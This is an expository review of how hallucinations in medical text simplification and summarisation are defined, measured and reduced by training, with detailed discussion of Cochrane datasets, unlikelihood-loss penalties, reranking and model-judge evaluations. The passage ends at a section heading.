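# Hallucination and factual inconsistency in medical text simplification and summarisation: measurement and training methods

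## What hallucination means when medical text is rewritten for patients

Doctors and researchers write hospital notes, radiology reports and research abstracts for one another, and many patients struggle to read them. Medical text simplification rewrites these texts in everyday language. Medical summarisation shortens them, and a summary for patients usually has to do both. Language models now do this fluently, but their output sometimes departs from the original. A summary may add information that isn't in the original, reverse an instruction or drop a warning. Researchers call such errors hallucinations or, more broadly, factual inconsistencies, and have spent several years trying to measure them and train models to avoid them.

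Here is an invented discharge note, of the kind a hospital doctor writes for a patient's primary care physician (PCP):

> Admitted with fever and productive cough. Chest X-ray: left lower lobe pneumonia. IV ceftriaxone for 2 days, then oral amoxicillin to complete 7 days. Lisinopril on hold for low blood pressure; do not restart before PCP visit. Repeat chest X-ray in 6 weeks.

And here is a faulty plain version of it:

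> You came to the hospital with a fever and a cough. An X-ray showed pneumonia, an infection of the lungs, which followed a bad cold. Your antibiotics last seven days in all, first through a vein and then by mouth. Keep taking lisinopril until you see your doctor.

The note is the source, the medical text that the model has to rewrite. The bad cold is unsupported content, a statement with no basis in the source. It may be true, since pneumonia often follows a cold, but the doctor did not record one. The lisinopril sentence is contradicted content, a statement that conflicts with the source. The doctor stopped this blood pressure drug because the patient's pressure was already low, and a patient who trusted the plain version would keep taking it. The term hallucination covers both faults. The missing X-ray appointment is an omission. The plain version contains no false statement about it,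 but the patient has no reason to go back for the scan that would show whether the lung has cleared. The phrase "an infection of the lungs" is an added explanation. It isn't in the note either, but it is correct and helps the reader. A simple search of the source would flag both the cold and this explanation, and researchers disagree about how an automatic check should treat added explanations.

All of these faults occur in real output. Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, had small open models rewrite discharge reports from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified hospital records. One report concerned a man with oesophageal cancer who came in with fever and vomiting. Qwen2.5 gave his age as 45, which appears nowhere in the report. It also left out the repeat liver tests that his doctors had asked for twice, although it was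 still 122 characters under its length limit. Falcon wrote that he received antibiotics for 24 hours, when he had been observed for more than 24 hours without them.

Across 100 summaries from each of seven models, unsupported facts ranged from 46 (DeepSeek-v2) to 150 (Phi3) per model, and contradicted facts from 25 (Gemma2) to 111 (Phi3). DeepSeek-v2 had the fewest unsupported facts but 102 contradicted ones, so a model with few errors of one kind can have many of the other. The summaries omitted follow-up instructions most often. By GPT-4's count, they comprehensively covered between 29% and 55% of these instructions, depending on the model.

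Studies define hallucination differently, which affects the error rates they report. Das and colleagues classify omissions as "faithfulness hallucinations". Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, count any misleading medical content as hallucination, whether or not there is a source to compare it with. *PERCS* (2025), a dataset of biomedical summaries for different kinds of reader, defines hallucination more narrowly, as one of four error categories, and excludes wrong definitions, contradictions and omissions from it. Hallucination rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare without checking what each team counted.

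### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if it agrees with its source, and factual if it agrees with what is true in the world. A summary that repeated a wrong dose from the doctor's note would be faithful but false. If the patient really did have a cold, the plain version above is true on that point but unfaithful. Most medical evaluations test faithfulness. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task in which research teams' systems rewrote abstracts. Ondov and colleagues told annotators to compare each output with the abstract, not with general medical consensus, because they wanted to preserve the findings of individual studies and thought consensus could be subjective.

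Much of the literature uses an older pair of terms, which *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) set out for news summaries. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, while an extrinsic one adds material that a reader could not infer from the source. One article in the study was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. A model summarising it wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which was intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but the model combined them wrongly. Another model called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", and the name "Nigel" was extrinsic.

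Later writers often equate intrinsic with contradicted and extrinsic with unverifiable, as *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) does, but the terms match only loosely. Maynez and colleagues called the Khan phrase a hallucination because the article did not confirm it, while "Nigel" came from outside the article but contradicts the man's name in it. "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" classify errors by where the material came from, but for a patient it matters more whether a statement conflicts with what the doctor wrote.

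Maynez and colleagues also described factual hallucinations, which are absent from the source but true. The Goldsmith article never gave the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and one model's summary both correctly included "2016". Maynez and colleagues argued that such additions are acceptable if they improve the summary. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) agreed that they can improve it, but noted that little work had gone into evaluating them. The medical equivalent is an explanation added to a patient summary. But more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the news study were wrong, so allowing additions requires some way to check whether they are true.

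### How a model learns to summarise, and how it writes

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect pairs of texts: a source x and a reference y, which is a plain version written by a person. They then adjust the model to make each word of the reference as probable as possible, given the source and the words before it. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)

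Suppose the reference is "Stop taking lisinopril until you see your doctor", which has eight words. (Real models work on tokens, which may be parts of words, but the principle is the same.) One model gives probability 0.9 to every word except "Stop", which gets 0.3 because the model gives "Keep" a higher probability. The log-likelihood is ln 0.3 + 7 × ln 0.9, or about −1.94. Another model gives "Stop" 0.9 but "see" only 0.3, because it gives "visit" a higher probability. Its log-likelihood is also −1.94. The objective scores the two models the same, even though replacing "Stop" with "Keep" could endanger a patient and replacing "see" with "visit" leaves the meaning unchanged. Maynez and colleagues made the general point that word-level log-likelihood does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful.

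Today's large general models learned to predict the next word on huge collections of text before their developers trained them to follow instructions, and a hospital may prompt one without any references. Ondov and colleagues trace hallucination to the mismatch between predicting the next word and doing a specialised task that needs knowledge or reasoning. They add that older, rule-based systems for biomedical simplification typically made grammatical errors but kept the facts intact, while neural systems often write perfectly grammatical text that gets the facts wrong.

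A trained model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and decoding turns those probabilities into text. Suppose that at the start of the lisinopril sentence the model gives 0.6 to "Keep" and 0.3 to "Stop". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, so it writes "Keep" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about six runs in ten begin with "Keep" and three with "Stop". A temperature setting below 1 makes the most probable word even more likely to be drawn. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each by a word, and retains those with the highest total probability. With two beams, both openings are kept after the first step, but the final output begins with "Stop" only if the rest of its sentence is more than twice as probable as the rest of the sentence after "Keep". With all these methods, the source affects the output only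 through the model's probabilities, so if a wrong sentence has the highest probability, a more thorough search is more likely to produce it.

### Where the errors come from

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, group the causes of hallucination into data, training and inference (the stage at which the model writes). In rewriting tasks, the data problem often lies in the reference texts the model learns from. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators examine summaries of 500 BBC articles, and in 76.9% of the journalists' own one-sentence summaries, all three marked at least one word as hallucinated. The journalists had written these sentences as introductions and drew on their own knowledge. Training on such pairs makes a model more likely to produce names and dates it can't find in the source, and the models in the study hallucinated in 73% to 79% of summaries. News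 introductions are an extreme case, but a similar problem occurs in medicine, where models fine-tuned on summaries from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, produce false statements about the date of that evidence.

Another cause is the need to reword the source. Copying its sentences introduces few factual errors but is useless to a patient, and any change in wording can change the meaning. *FactPICO* (2024), an evaluation of plain-language summaries by three models, found a clear trade-off between simplicity and factuality. Alpaca's summaries were the most factual, and GPT-4 and Llama-2 added significantly more false information.

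Models also fill gaps in the source with general knowledge, such as what usually comes next in a clinical abstract. Ondov and colleagues describe a system that rewrote abstracts sentence by sentence. Given only the opening of a study of neck and shoulder pain in 308 Japanese women after childbirth, it invented a results passage in which 61.4% of the women had pain. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) likewise attributed names with no counterpart in the source to patterns learned in pretraining (the initial training on general text).

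In the BBC study, the pretrained model had the highest share of faithful summaries, 26.9% against 20.7% to 24.7% for the others, so pretraining does not necessarily make models less faithful. Broad exposure to text seems to help a model interpret the source, but also to lead it to fill gaps in the source with plausible material.

### What the automatic scores measure

Checking every output against its source takes expert time, so researchers rely heavily on automatic scores. The most common is ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that an output shares with a reference. If the reference is again "Stop taking lisinopril until you see your doctor", the dangerous output "Keep taking lisinopril until you see your doctor" shares seven of its eight words and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.88 out of 1. A safe paraphrase, "Do not use your blood pressure pills before your next visit", shares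 only "your" and gets 0.11.

| Score | What it compares | What it picks up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Word sequences in output and reference | Coverage in the reference's own words | Reversals of a single word; good paraphrases |
| BERTScore | Words in output and reference, by numerical representations of their meaning in context | Paraphrase | Small changes with large medical consequences |
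| SARI | Words kept, added and deleted, against source and references | Simplifying edits like those of the references | Whether an added word is true |
| Entailment metric | Output and source, through a classifier that judges whether one follows from the other | Unsupported and contradicted content | Omissions; the difference between an added explanation and an invention |
| Question-answering metric | Answers to the same questions from two texts | Facts that differ between the texts | Anything no question touches |
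| Model judge | Output and source, through a prompted language model | Whatever errors the prompt describes | Errors outside the prompt, and those the judge overlooks |

Maynez and colleagues compared several of these measures with human judgements of faithfulness, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. Entailment correlated best, though only moderately, at 0.431, followed by ROUGE-1 at 0.197, BERTScore at 0.190 and question answering at 0.044. They suspected that errors compound in question answering, because a hallucinated summary leads to questions about hallucinated content. A system can also score well on entailment just by copying sentences from the source, since a copied sentence always follows from it.

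Results on medical text do not fully match these. Ondov and colleagues found that SARI, a metric designed for simplification, was among the worst at tracking expert ratings of simplicity and accuracy, even with four references per sentence, and that BERTScore did much better. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, tested ten automatic metrics against how well lay readers answered questions about a summary. The only significant predictor was a question-answering metric, the type that had come last in the news study. But this test measured comprehension rather than faithfulness, and a metric may be useful for one and not the other.

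Model judges are more flexible and can describe subtler faults. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), the model Mistral assessed 103 patient summaries, and most of the errors were small inaccuracies or unsupported inferences, such as a wrong date or a suggestion that the patient had not been taking a medicine. However, a judge depends on its instructions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces a prompt for checking clinical notes against transcripts of the consultation. The judge must check each item in the note that is worded differently from the transcript and decide whether the difference would change a clinician's understanding. A judge following this procedure would check the lisinopril sentence in the invented summary above but miss the omitted X-ray, because it only checks what the summary contains.

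Readability has its own scores. The usual one is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid grade is calculated from sentence length and syllables per word, so it doesn't measure meaning. "Stop taking lisinopril until you see your doctor" has a grade of 8.2, and so does the same sentence with "Keep" in place of "Stop". Replacing "lisinopril" with "this pill" lowers the grade to 3.7, but the sentence no longer tells the patient which pill. The grade is also not a reliable guide to how well readers understand a text. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the model-written summaries all had easier grades than the human-written ones, yet readers answered more questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries.

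### Why patients are a special case

A doctor may notice an error in the summary of a patient's stay, but the patient usually cannot, and often has no readable original to check it against. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 300 lay participants answers to medical questions, some from doctors and some from a language model. Participants rated the model's answers that physicians had judged low in accuracy about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and reported understanding them better (4.56 out of 5, against 4.32). The experiment tested question answering with an older model, so it is indirect evidence about rewritten notes, though patients have to trust those in a similar way.

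In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, patients reported confidence in understanding 98% of the summaries, compared with 26% of the original reports, and radiologists judged that 83% of the summaries represented the findings extremely or very well. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, doctors reviewed the simplified reports before patients saw them and considered 10.5% potentially misleading. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a meta-analysis of 38 studies, estimates that about 1 simplified report in 100 contains a clinically significant error. These studies used different criteria, but even the lowest error rate matters when patients cannot tell which reports are wrong.

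Lay readers' ratings of faithfulness are therefore weak evidence that a text is faithful. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats them only as a measure of perception and checks the summaries against the source abstracts separately. Its 50 lay readers understood more from summaries tailored to their own questions than from expert-written ones. The personalisation methods tested could also introduce hallucinations, so a summary may well improve readers' understanding while being less accurate.

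The other difficulty is that plain language has to depart from the source's wording. Ondov and colleagues list five ways to deal with a difficult term: substitute a common one ("heart attack" for "myocardial infarction"), explain it, generalise it ("lab test" for "nucleic acid amplification test"), give an example, or omit it. Each can go wrong. For example, an explanation may be false, a general word may lose a detail the patient needs, and an example may suggest a disease the patient does not have. Their annotators marked 10,314 difficult terms in 400 abstracts, about 26 per abstract. A check that penalises every departure from the source would therefore penalise many of the changes that make the text readable.

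## Cochrane reviews: training penalties on jargon and on unsupported names

Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, each of which gathers the available studies on a health question and combines their results. Every review has a technical abstract and a plain-language summary, usually by the same authors, so the Cochrane library holds thousands of medical texts alongside expert plain versions. Devaraj, Wallace and colleagues (2021) built a training set from these pairs in *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts* and used it to test a penalty on jargon. Other teams have since trained models on Cochrane summaries, and *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) still describes them as a "natural corpus" of expert simplifications. But Cochrane's authors write the plain summary from the full review, not from the abstract, which affects what a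 model learns from the pairs.

### The dataset and its mismatched references

Cochrane abstracts follow a standard order: background, objectives, search methods, selection criteria, data collection and analysis, main results, authors' conclusions. The plain-language summaries vary much more in structure. Devaraj and colleagues noticed that the two texts corresponded mostly in the results and conclusions, so they tried to keep only those parts. They cut everything before the main results from each abstract, and kept each summary from the first section containing a phrase such as "found", "evidence" or "study characteristic". After they dropped pairs of very unequal length and texts too long for their model, 4,459 of the original 7,820 pairs remained.

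Some references match their source passages well. In one pair, the source reports that very low birth weight babies on high-volume feeds gained more weight, with a "mean difference 6.20 g/kg/d" and a confidence interval, and the reference says that babies who receive more milk gain weight more quickly. But Bakker and Kamps (2024), in *Cochrane-auto*, compared ten pairs by hand and found that 30 of the 98 plain sentences had no counterpart in the source passage. Two of the 30 were elaborations, and the other 28 gave information from elsewhere in the review. A model that reproduced these references perfectly would therefore write unsupported content in about 29% of its sentences.

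The best-known example is the date of the evidence. Cochrane's *Standards for the reporting of Plain Language Summaries* (2013) require every summary to state how recent its evidence is, and suggest the wording "The evidence is current to MM YYYY". Review authors are supposed to take the date from the search methods in the abstract and put it with the study characteristics in the summary. So when Devaraj and colleagues cut the texts, they removed the date from the source but often left it in the reference. In *Cochrane plain language summaries are highly heterogeneous*, Jelicic Kadic, Fidahic and colleagues (2016) checked 1,738 summaries published between March 2013 and January 2015 and found that 57% gave the month and year of the search. If the training set is at all similar, a large share of its references contain a date that is missing from the source.

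Supervised fine-tuning on such pairs teaches a model to make the date up. The words "The evidence is current to" recur in many references, so a model gets a better log-likelihood by giving them a high probability. It cannot predict the month and year, so it spreads its probability over dates that were common in training. Generating the sentence still requires picking one, and if sixty months were equally common, the choice would be right one time in sixty. Statements about how current the evidence is were the most common hallucination in every model that Devaraj and colleagues trained. One output opened with "The evidence is up-to-date as of February 2016", although the source gave no date.

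Restoring the missing parts of the abstract would bring back the search date, but much else in the summary would still have no match there. Bakker and Kamps (2025), in *Section-level Simplification of Biomedical Abstracts*, paired whole abstracts with whole summaries. An automatic aligner found no matching abstract sentence for 161 of the 323 sentences in their 22 test summaries. The aligner probably missed matches for some of these, but many are background that the review's authors added for lay readers.

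Another option is to delete unmatched sentences from the references, as researchers have also done with discharge instructions. Bakker and Kamps (2024) did this and also discarded every pair in which fewer than half of the source sentences had a match, which left only 894 training pairs. A model trained on these whole passages got a lower SARI score than the same model trained on the uncleaned data (31.6 against 34.1). Cleaning helped only when they rewrote the text sentence by sentence and had a separate model decide beforehand which sentences to copy, reword, split, merge or delete (35.5). They suspected that the smaller dataset and the loss of useful elaborations had both done harm. They did not count hallucinations, so their scores don't show whether cleaning reduced them. *Multilingual Simplification of Medical Texts* (2023), which introduced another Cochrane dataset, notes that keeping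 only the most similar sentence pairs also leaves references that copy more of the source.

Most of the unmatched sentences are presumably true. *PlainQAFact* (2025), an automatic check for plain-language summaries, labels all of the Cochrane plain sentences in its dataset as factual because the review authors wrote them. This is slightly too generous, because references can also contain contradicted content. Bakker and Kamps (2025) reprint a review of blunt surgical needles whose abstract gives a relative risk of needle stick injuries of 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.68), which means a reduction of 69% (interval 32% to 86%). The plain summary gets the 69% right but gives the interval as 14% to 68%, which does not include 69%.

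### A penalty on jargon

Devaraj and colleagues used BART, a pretrained model that reads the whole source before it writes. They started from a version already fine-tuned on XSum, the collection of BBC articles in which Maynez and colleagues found many reference summaries containing hallucinations. After ordinary fine-tuning on the Cochrane pairs, BART simplified very little. It mostly deleted some sentences and copied others. About 79% of the four-word sequences in its outputs also occurred in the source, compared with 14% for the human references.

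To move the model away from technical wording, the team added an unlikelihood loss. Ordinary fine-tuning maximises log p(y | x), which is the same as minimising −log p(y | x). Unlikelihood loss adds a cost for each word s that the model should avoid:

−log(1 − p(s | y₁, …, y_t₋₁, x))

This penalty is zero when the model gives s no probability, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. With natural logarithms, a jargon word at probability 0.6 has a penalty of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, while the same word at 0.1 has a penalty of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Training therefore acts most strongly against jargon that the model is likely to produce. Devaraj and colleagues widened this difference by applying the penalty only where the unwanted word is the model's top choice. A word at 0.1 rarely is, so it usually receives no penalty, whereas a word at 0.6 always receives one.

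They also needed a list of unwanted words. They trained a simple classifier (a logistic regression) to tell technical abstracts from plain summaries by how often each word occurs, which it did with 93% accuracy. The classifier gives each word a weight w, and a negative weight marks a word typical of abstracts. The words with negative weights became the list S, and a softmax formula turned the weights into penalties:

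w′_s = exp(|w_s| / T) / Σ exp(|w_i| / T), summing over all words i in S

With the temperature T at 2, the setting they chose, the sign "%" (weight −5.4) counts about 2.8 times as much as the word "bias" (−3.3). The full training loss is then

loss = −log p(y | x) − α × Σ w′_s × log(1 − p(s | y₁, …, y_t₋₁, x))

where the sum covers every position t at which a listed word s is the model's top choice. The constant α sets how much the penalty matters relative to the references. The weights w′ add up to 1 over the whole list, so each is small, and α has to be large to have any effect. The team settled on 100 after reading sample outputs.

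The heaviest weights fell on "0", "%", "CI" (for confidence interval) and "95", followed by words like "significant" and "bias". No disease or drug appears among the top fifteen. So although the aim was to discourage jargon, much of the penalty was really on statistics, and this is reflected in the results:

| | Source abstracts | Human references | BART, fine-tuned | BART with jargon penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
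| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 14.4 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| Length in tokens | 492 | 255 | 228 | 164 |
| Four-word sequences copied from source | – | 14% | 79% | 49% |
| ROUGE-1 | – | – | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| SARI | – | – | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The reading grade fell by about a year and a half, to below that of the human references, and the model copied much less. But the outputs also became 28% shorter, partly because they left out numbers. Devaraj and colleagues devised a measure of technical language based on how predictable a text is to a model trained on scientific papers. It separated abstracts from plain summaries better than the Flesch-Kincaid grade did, but the penalty made no difference to this score (0.55 with and without it). The lower grade may therefore come more from shorter sentences than from plainer vocabulary.

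One of their examples, in which each model makes an error, comes from a text comparing tests for early signs of cervical cancer. The older smear test had a sensitivity of 62.5%, meaning that it caught that share of the women with precancerous changes, while an HPV test caught 89.9%. Later in the same sentence, the source gives the smear test's specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly cleared, as 96.6%. BART without the penalty copied the start of the sentence and skipped to the end, so its output gives the smear test a sensitivity of 96.6%. Nearly every word comes from the source, but the output has the smear test catching more cases than the HPV test instead of far fewer.

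The penalised model avoided that mistake by leaving out all of these percentages. It instead described the HPV tests as more accurate, although in the source they miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms. It also combined two sentences into the claim that HPV tests cause unnecessary referrals because the smear test misses cases. In the source, the missed cases are why a negative HPV result is more reassuring.

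When the team raised α, the outputs became shorter and easier to read but left out more and contained more hallucinations, repetition and misspellings. The misspelt words were mostly names of drugs and diseases, such as "necrotise enterulitis" for necrotising enterocolitis. At α of 1,000 and above, the text became less coherent. The formula would lead one to expect these problems, because the penalty lowers the probability of an unwanted word but has no term for what should replace it. The probability goes to other words, whether or not they are accurate, and when α is very large the references have too little influence to correct this. Devaraj and colleagues based these observations on their own reading of outputs for 40 abstracts and gave no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

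*NapSS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead splits the job into two stages. For each sentence of a reference, Lu, Li and colleagues found the source sentence that contained the largest proportion of its words, then trained a classifier to pick out such sentences in new texts. In the second stage, BART rewrites only the chosen sentences, with a list of key phrases from the whole source placed in front to preserve the flow of the original. The classifier is weak, with an accuracy of about 62%, compared with about 53% for keeping every sentence.

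Even so, six computer scientists who rated outputs for 100 abstracts on a scale from 0 to 2 gave NapSS 1.66 for factuality, against 1.17 for the jargon-penalty model. NapSS scored lower on simplicity, at 1.12 against 1.43. The raters also had to mark down omissions under factuality, so the jargon-penalty model may have lost points because its outputs were short rather than wrong. NapSS also made errors. In a review of two schedules of hormone treatment for prostate cancer, it wrote that intermittent treatment was as effective as continuous treatment in reducing adverse events. According to the source, the two were equally good for potency, and intermittent treatment may have slightly reduced adverse events.

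### Penalties on long words and unsupported names

Flores, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Text Simplification*, kept BART and the unlikelihood loss but penalised different words. Their readability penalty weights each word by its Flesch-Kincaid grade, calculated as if the word were a whole sentence. "Attack" has a grade of 0.39 + 11.8 × 2 − 15.59 = 8.4. "Exacerbation", with five syllables, has a grade of 43.8, so at the same probability its penalty is about five times as large. As in the earlier method, the penalty applies only to the model's top choice at each position. The trained model learned to write "asthma attack" where the source had "asthma exacerbation".

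Used alone, the readability penalty led to hallucinations, so the team added a consistency penalty. At each position in training they take the word that the model finds most probable, and set aside any that occur in the source or the reference. From the rest they keep only named entities, which they find with a general-purpose program that marks things like people, places, dates and numbers. Unlikelihood loss then lowers the probability of these unsupported names. The total loss is

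loss = −log p(y | x) + λ_R × UL_R + λ_C × UL_C

where UL_R is the readability penalty, UL_C the consistency penalty, and the two constants set their strength.

The consistency penalty covers only a small share of possible errors. A model that wrote "Keep taking" for "Stop taking" would not be penalised, since neither phrase is a name. The penalty also does not fix mismatched references. If the reference contains a search date that the source lacks, the model can predict that date without penalty, and the ordinary loss still rewards it for writing the sentence. Flores and colleagues suggest these date sentences as a source of the remaining hallucinations. When they removed the exemption for words in the reference, the reading grade changed slightly, from 8.0 to 7.7, and BERTScore stayed at 0.86, but they did not report whether the change reduced errors.

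They also changed the decoding. Ordinary beam search ranks partial texts by probability. Their version pauses at regular intervals and reranks them by a score r that combines the reading grade with BERTScore, which stands in for consistency. Both are first put on a scale from 0 to 1:

r_F = (20 − grade) / 16, for grades between 4 and 20

r_B = (BERTScore − 0.60) / 0.40, for BERTScores of 0.60 or more

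r = (2 × r_F × r_B / (r_F + r_B))²

A partial text with a grade of 8 and a BERTScore of 0.87 has an r_F of 12/16 = 0.75 and an r_B of 0.27/0.40 = 0.675. Their harmonic mean is 0.711, and its square is about 0.51. A partial text that contains a named entity not in the source receives a score of zero.

The formula gives a lot of weight to readability. A competing text with a grade of 7 would get the same score of 0.51 with a BERTScore of only about 0.853, so one school grade makes up for a drop of 0.017 in BERTScore. That drop is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest average BERTScores of the systems that Flores and colleagues tested on Cochrane, which is at most 0.011.

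Another experiment inserted a dictionary definition after each difficult term in the model's source text. This brought no benefit, and one example suggests it might be risky. In an abstract about asthma, where "PEF" stands for peak expiratory flow (a measure of how fast a patient can breathe out), the automatic lookup supplied the definition of an antibiotic.

To measure faithfulness, the team had GPT-4 act as a model judge. For 50 outputs from each system, it decided whether the summary contained untruthful or misleading facts that the source did not support. These are the results on Cochrane:

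| Model | Reading grade | BERTScore | Outputs flagged, of 50 | Four-word overlap with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 12.2 | 0.871 | 10 | 53% |
| Jargon penalty of Devaraj and colleagues | 11.0 | 0.873 | 15 | 39% |
| NapSS | 12.1 | 0.869 | 21 | 52% |
| Readability penalty only | 8.7 | 0.863 | 41 | – |
| Consistency penalty only | 11.9 | 0.870 | 16 | – |
| Both penalties | 8.0 | 0.862 | 27 | 16% |
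| Reranking only | 8.6 | 0.873 | 20 | 10% |
| Both penalties and reranking | 7.5 | 0.866 | 38 | – |

The readability penalty lowered the reading level by more than three school grades but quadrupled the number of flagged outputs to 41. Adding the consistency penalty cut that number to 27 without any loss of readability, so it seems to partly correct the problem. Used alone, the consistency penalty did not improve on plain fine-tuning (16 flagged outputs against 10), though with 50 outputs a difference of six could easily be chance.

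Reranking alone looks like the best compromise, because it gave nearly the same grade as the two penalties combined and had fewer flagged outputs. Oddly, combining all three methods raised the number of flagged outputs to 38. Perhaps the penalties made risky simple wordings more probable and reranking then selected them, but Flores and colleagues did not test this. Their filter for unsupported names can't have caught everything, since the judge still flagged 20 of the 50 outputs from reranking alone.

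Between plain fine-tuning and the readability penalty, BERTScore fell only from 0.871 to 0.863, while the share of flagged outputs rose from one in five to four in five. A developer who relied on BERTScore would conclude that the penalty had made the text much easier to read with almost no loss of quality.

The team repeated the comparison on two other datasets. One has 2,269 radiology reports from a large city hospital, which doctors had simplified. The other, MedEasi, has 1,697 sentence pairs, mostly from medical manuals and Wikipedia.

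| Model | Radiology: grade | Radiology: flagged, of 50 | MedEasi: grade | MedEasi: flagged, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 3.3 | 19 | 10.2 | 28 |
| Jargon penalty of Devaraj and colleagues | 3.0 | 28 | 10.6 | 2 |
| NapSS | 3.2 | 42 | 5.7 | 33 |
| Both penalties | 3.0 | 19 | 8.5 | 23 |
| Reranking only | 3.1 | 21 | 8.3 | 26 |
| Both penalties and reranking | 2.9 | 23 | 7.3 | 31 |

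The penalties did not make outputs less faithful on radiology reports or MedEasi. On radiology reports, the number of flagged outputs stayed at 19, but there was little room to simplify because the sentences were already short and the reading grade was about 3. The MedEasi results are more encouraging, since the penalties lowered the grade by 1.7 and the judge flagged slightly fewer outputs than for plain fine-tuning. Simpler wording therefore does not always mean more errors. The low grade of NapSS on MedEasi is misleading because it sometimes wrote phrases instead of full sentences, which lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade.

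### Copying and apparent faithfulness

Flores and colleagues attribute the Cochrane results to copying. They argue that the older systems appear faithful because they repeat the source, which leaves little room for error, while their own models reword it, which risks more errors. At first sight, the overlap figures fit this explanation. Plain fine-tuning had 53% overlap and 10 flagged outputs, while the model with both penalties had 16% overlap and 27 flagged outputs.

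The other systems fit the pattern less well. NapSS copied as much as plain fine-tuning (52%), but the judge flagged twice as many of its outputs. Reranking alone copied least (10%), yet had fewer flagged outputs than the two penalties and about as many as NapSS. Across the five systems with both figures, the rank correlation between overlap and flagged outputs is −0.5, which is in the expected direction but means little with so few systems. Copying probably explains part of why plain fine-tuning had fewer flagged outputs on Cochrane than on the other two datasets, despite the mismatched references. It may also explain why the jargon-penalty model had only 2 flagged outputs on MedEasi, where its text had a higher reading grade than plain fine-tuning's, but there are no overlap figures for MedEasi to confirm this.

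Text copied mostly from the source can still contain factual errors. The output that gave the wrong sensitivity for the smear test consisted almost entirely of copied words. Bakker and Kamps show a similar error in their baseline, a BART model trained on an updated version of the Cochrane pairs. It copied a sentence about blood flow in the legs but changed the confidence interval from "0.04 to 0.11" to "1.04 to 0.11", making the lower bound higher than the upper bound. Both outputs would score highly on a check that measured only overlap with the source.

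Flores and colleagues also say that the judge was too strict and that some of the errors it flagged were minor. In their example, from a review of Chinese herbal medicines for nerve damage in diabetes, the source mentions "26 self concocted Chinese herbal compound prescriptions" and the output has "26 self-treatments of 26 Chinese herbal medicine prescriptions". The judge marked this as an inconsistency, but the researchers thought the summary still captured the overall message.

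That is debatable. A lay reader would probably take "self-treatments" to mean that patients treated themselves, which the source does not say. The same output contains a worse error. The source advises caution in interpreting any positive findings and concludes that there is no evidence to support the medicines' effectiveness or safety. The output advises caution in using the medicines, which suggests that a careful patient could take them. The judge was strict about the smaller error but missed this one. Its explanation criticised the summary for leaving out the lack of evidence but did not mention the changed warning.

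GPT-4 judged every system, so its strictness could explain the differences between them only if it flagged paraphrase more readily than copied text. This is possible, since a judge that flags small changes in wording will flag more outputs from a model that rewords everything. GPT-4's explanation of the herbal medicine case also lists omissions, which the prompt did not ask about, so some of the flagged outputs may be incomplete rather than hallucinated. That might account for NapSS's poor results, as its first stage discards sentences. It would not explain why GPT-4 flagged NapSS more often than the jargon-penalty model on all three datasets, while human raters, who also counted omissions, found NapSS more factual.

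Human ratings of faithfulness would have helped to settle this, but Flores and colleagues asked people only about readability. On 30 Cochrane examples, raters found the output of the model with both penalties easier to read than plain BART's in 43% of cases, compared with 27% for reranking alone and 3% for NapSS. Agreement between raters was close to chance. When GPT-4 was prompted to simplify the same texts without fine-tuning, raters found its output easier in 93% of cases, at a reading grade of 10.0, partly because it left out minor details. The model judge did not check GPT-4's summaries, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model has to trade faithfulness for readability in the same way. In Ondov and colleagues' shared task on biomedical abstracts, the most fluent systems generally also got high ratings for factual accuracy, so the trade-off may be less severe for newer models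 than it was for BART.

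## Expert checks of plain-language summaries: FactPICO and PLABA

In the Cochrane experiments, most of the error counts came from a model judge, and some of its verdicts were doubtful. Several teams have instead had people compare plain-language versions of research abstracts with the originals, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, medical students found false additions in almost a third of GPT-4's summaries. In another, experts rated an older GPT model slightly above the average human writer for faithfulness.

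### Insertion, deletion and substitution

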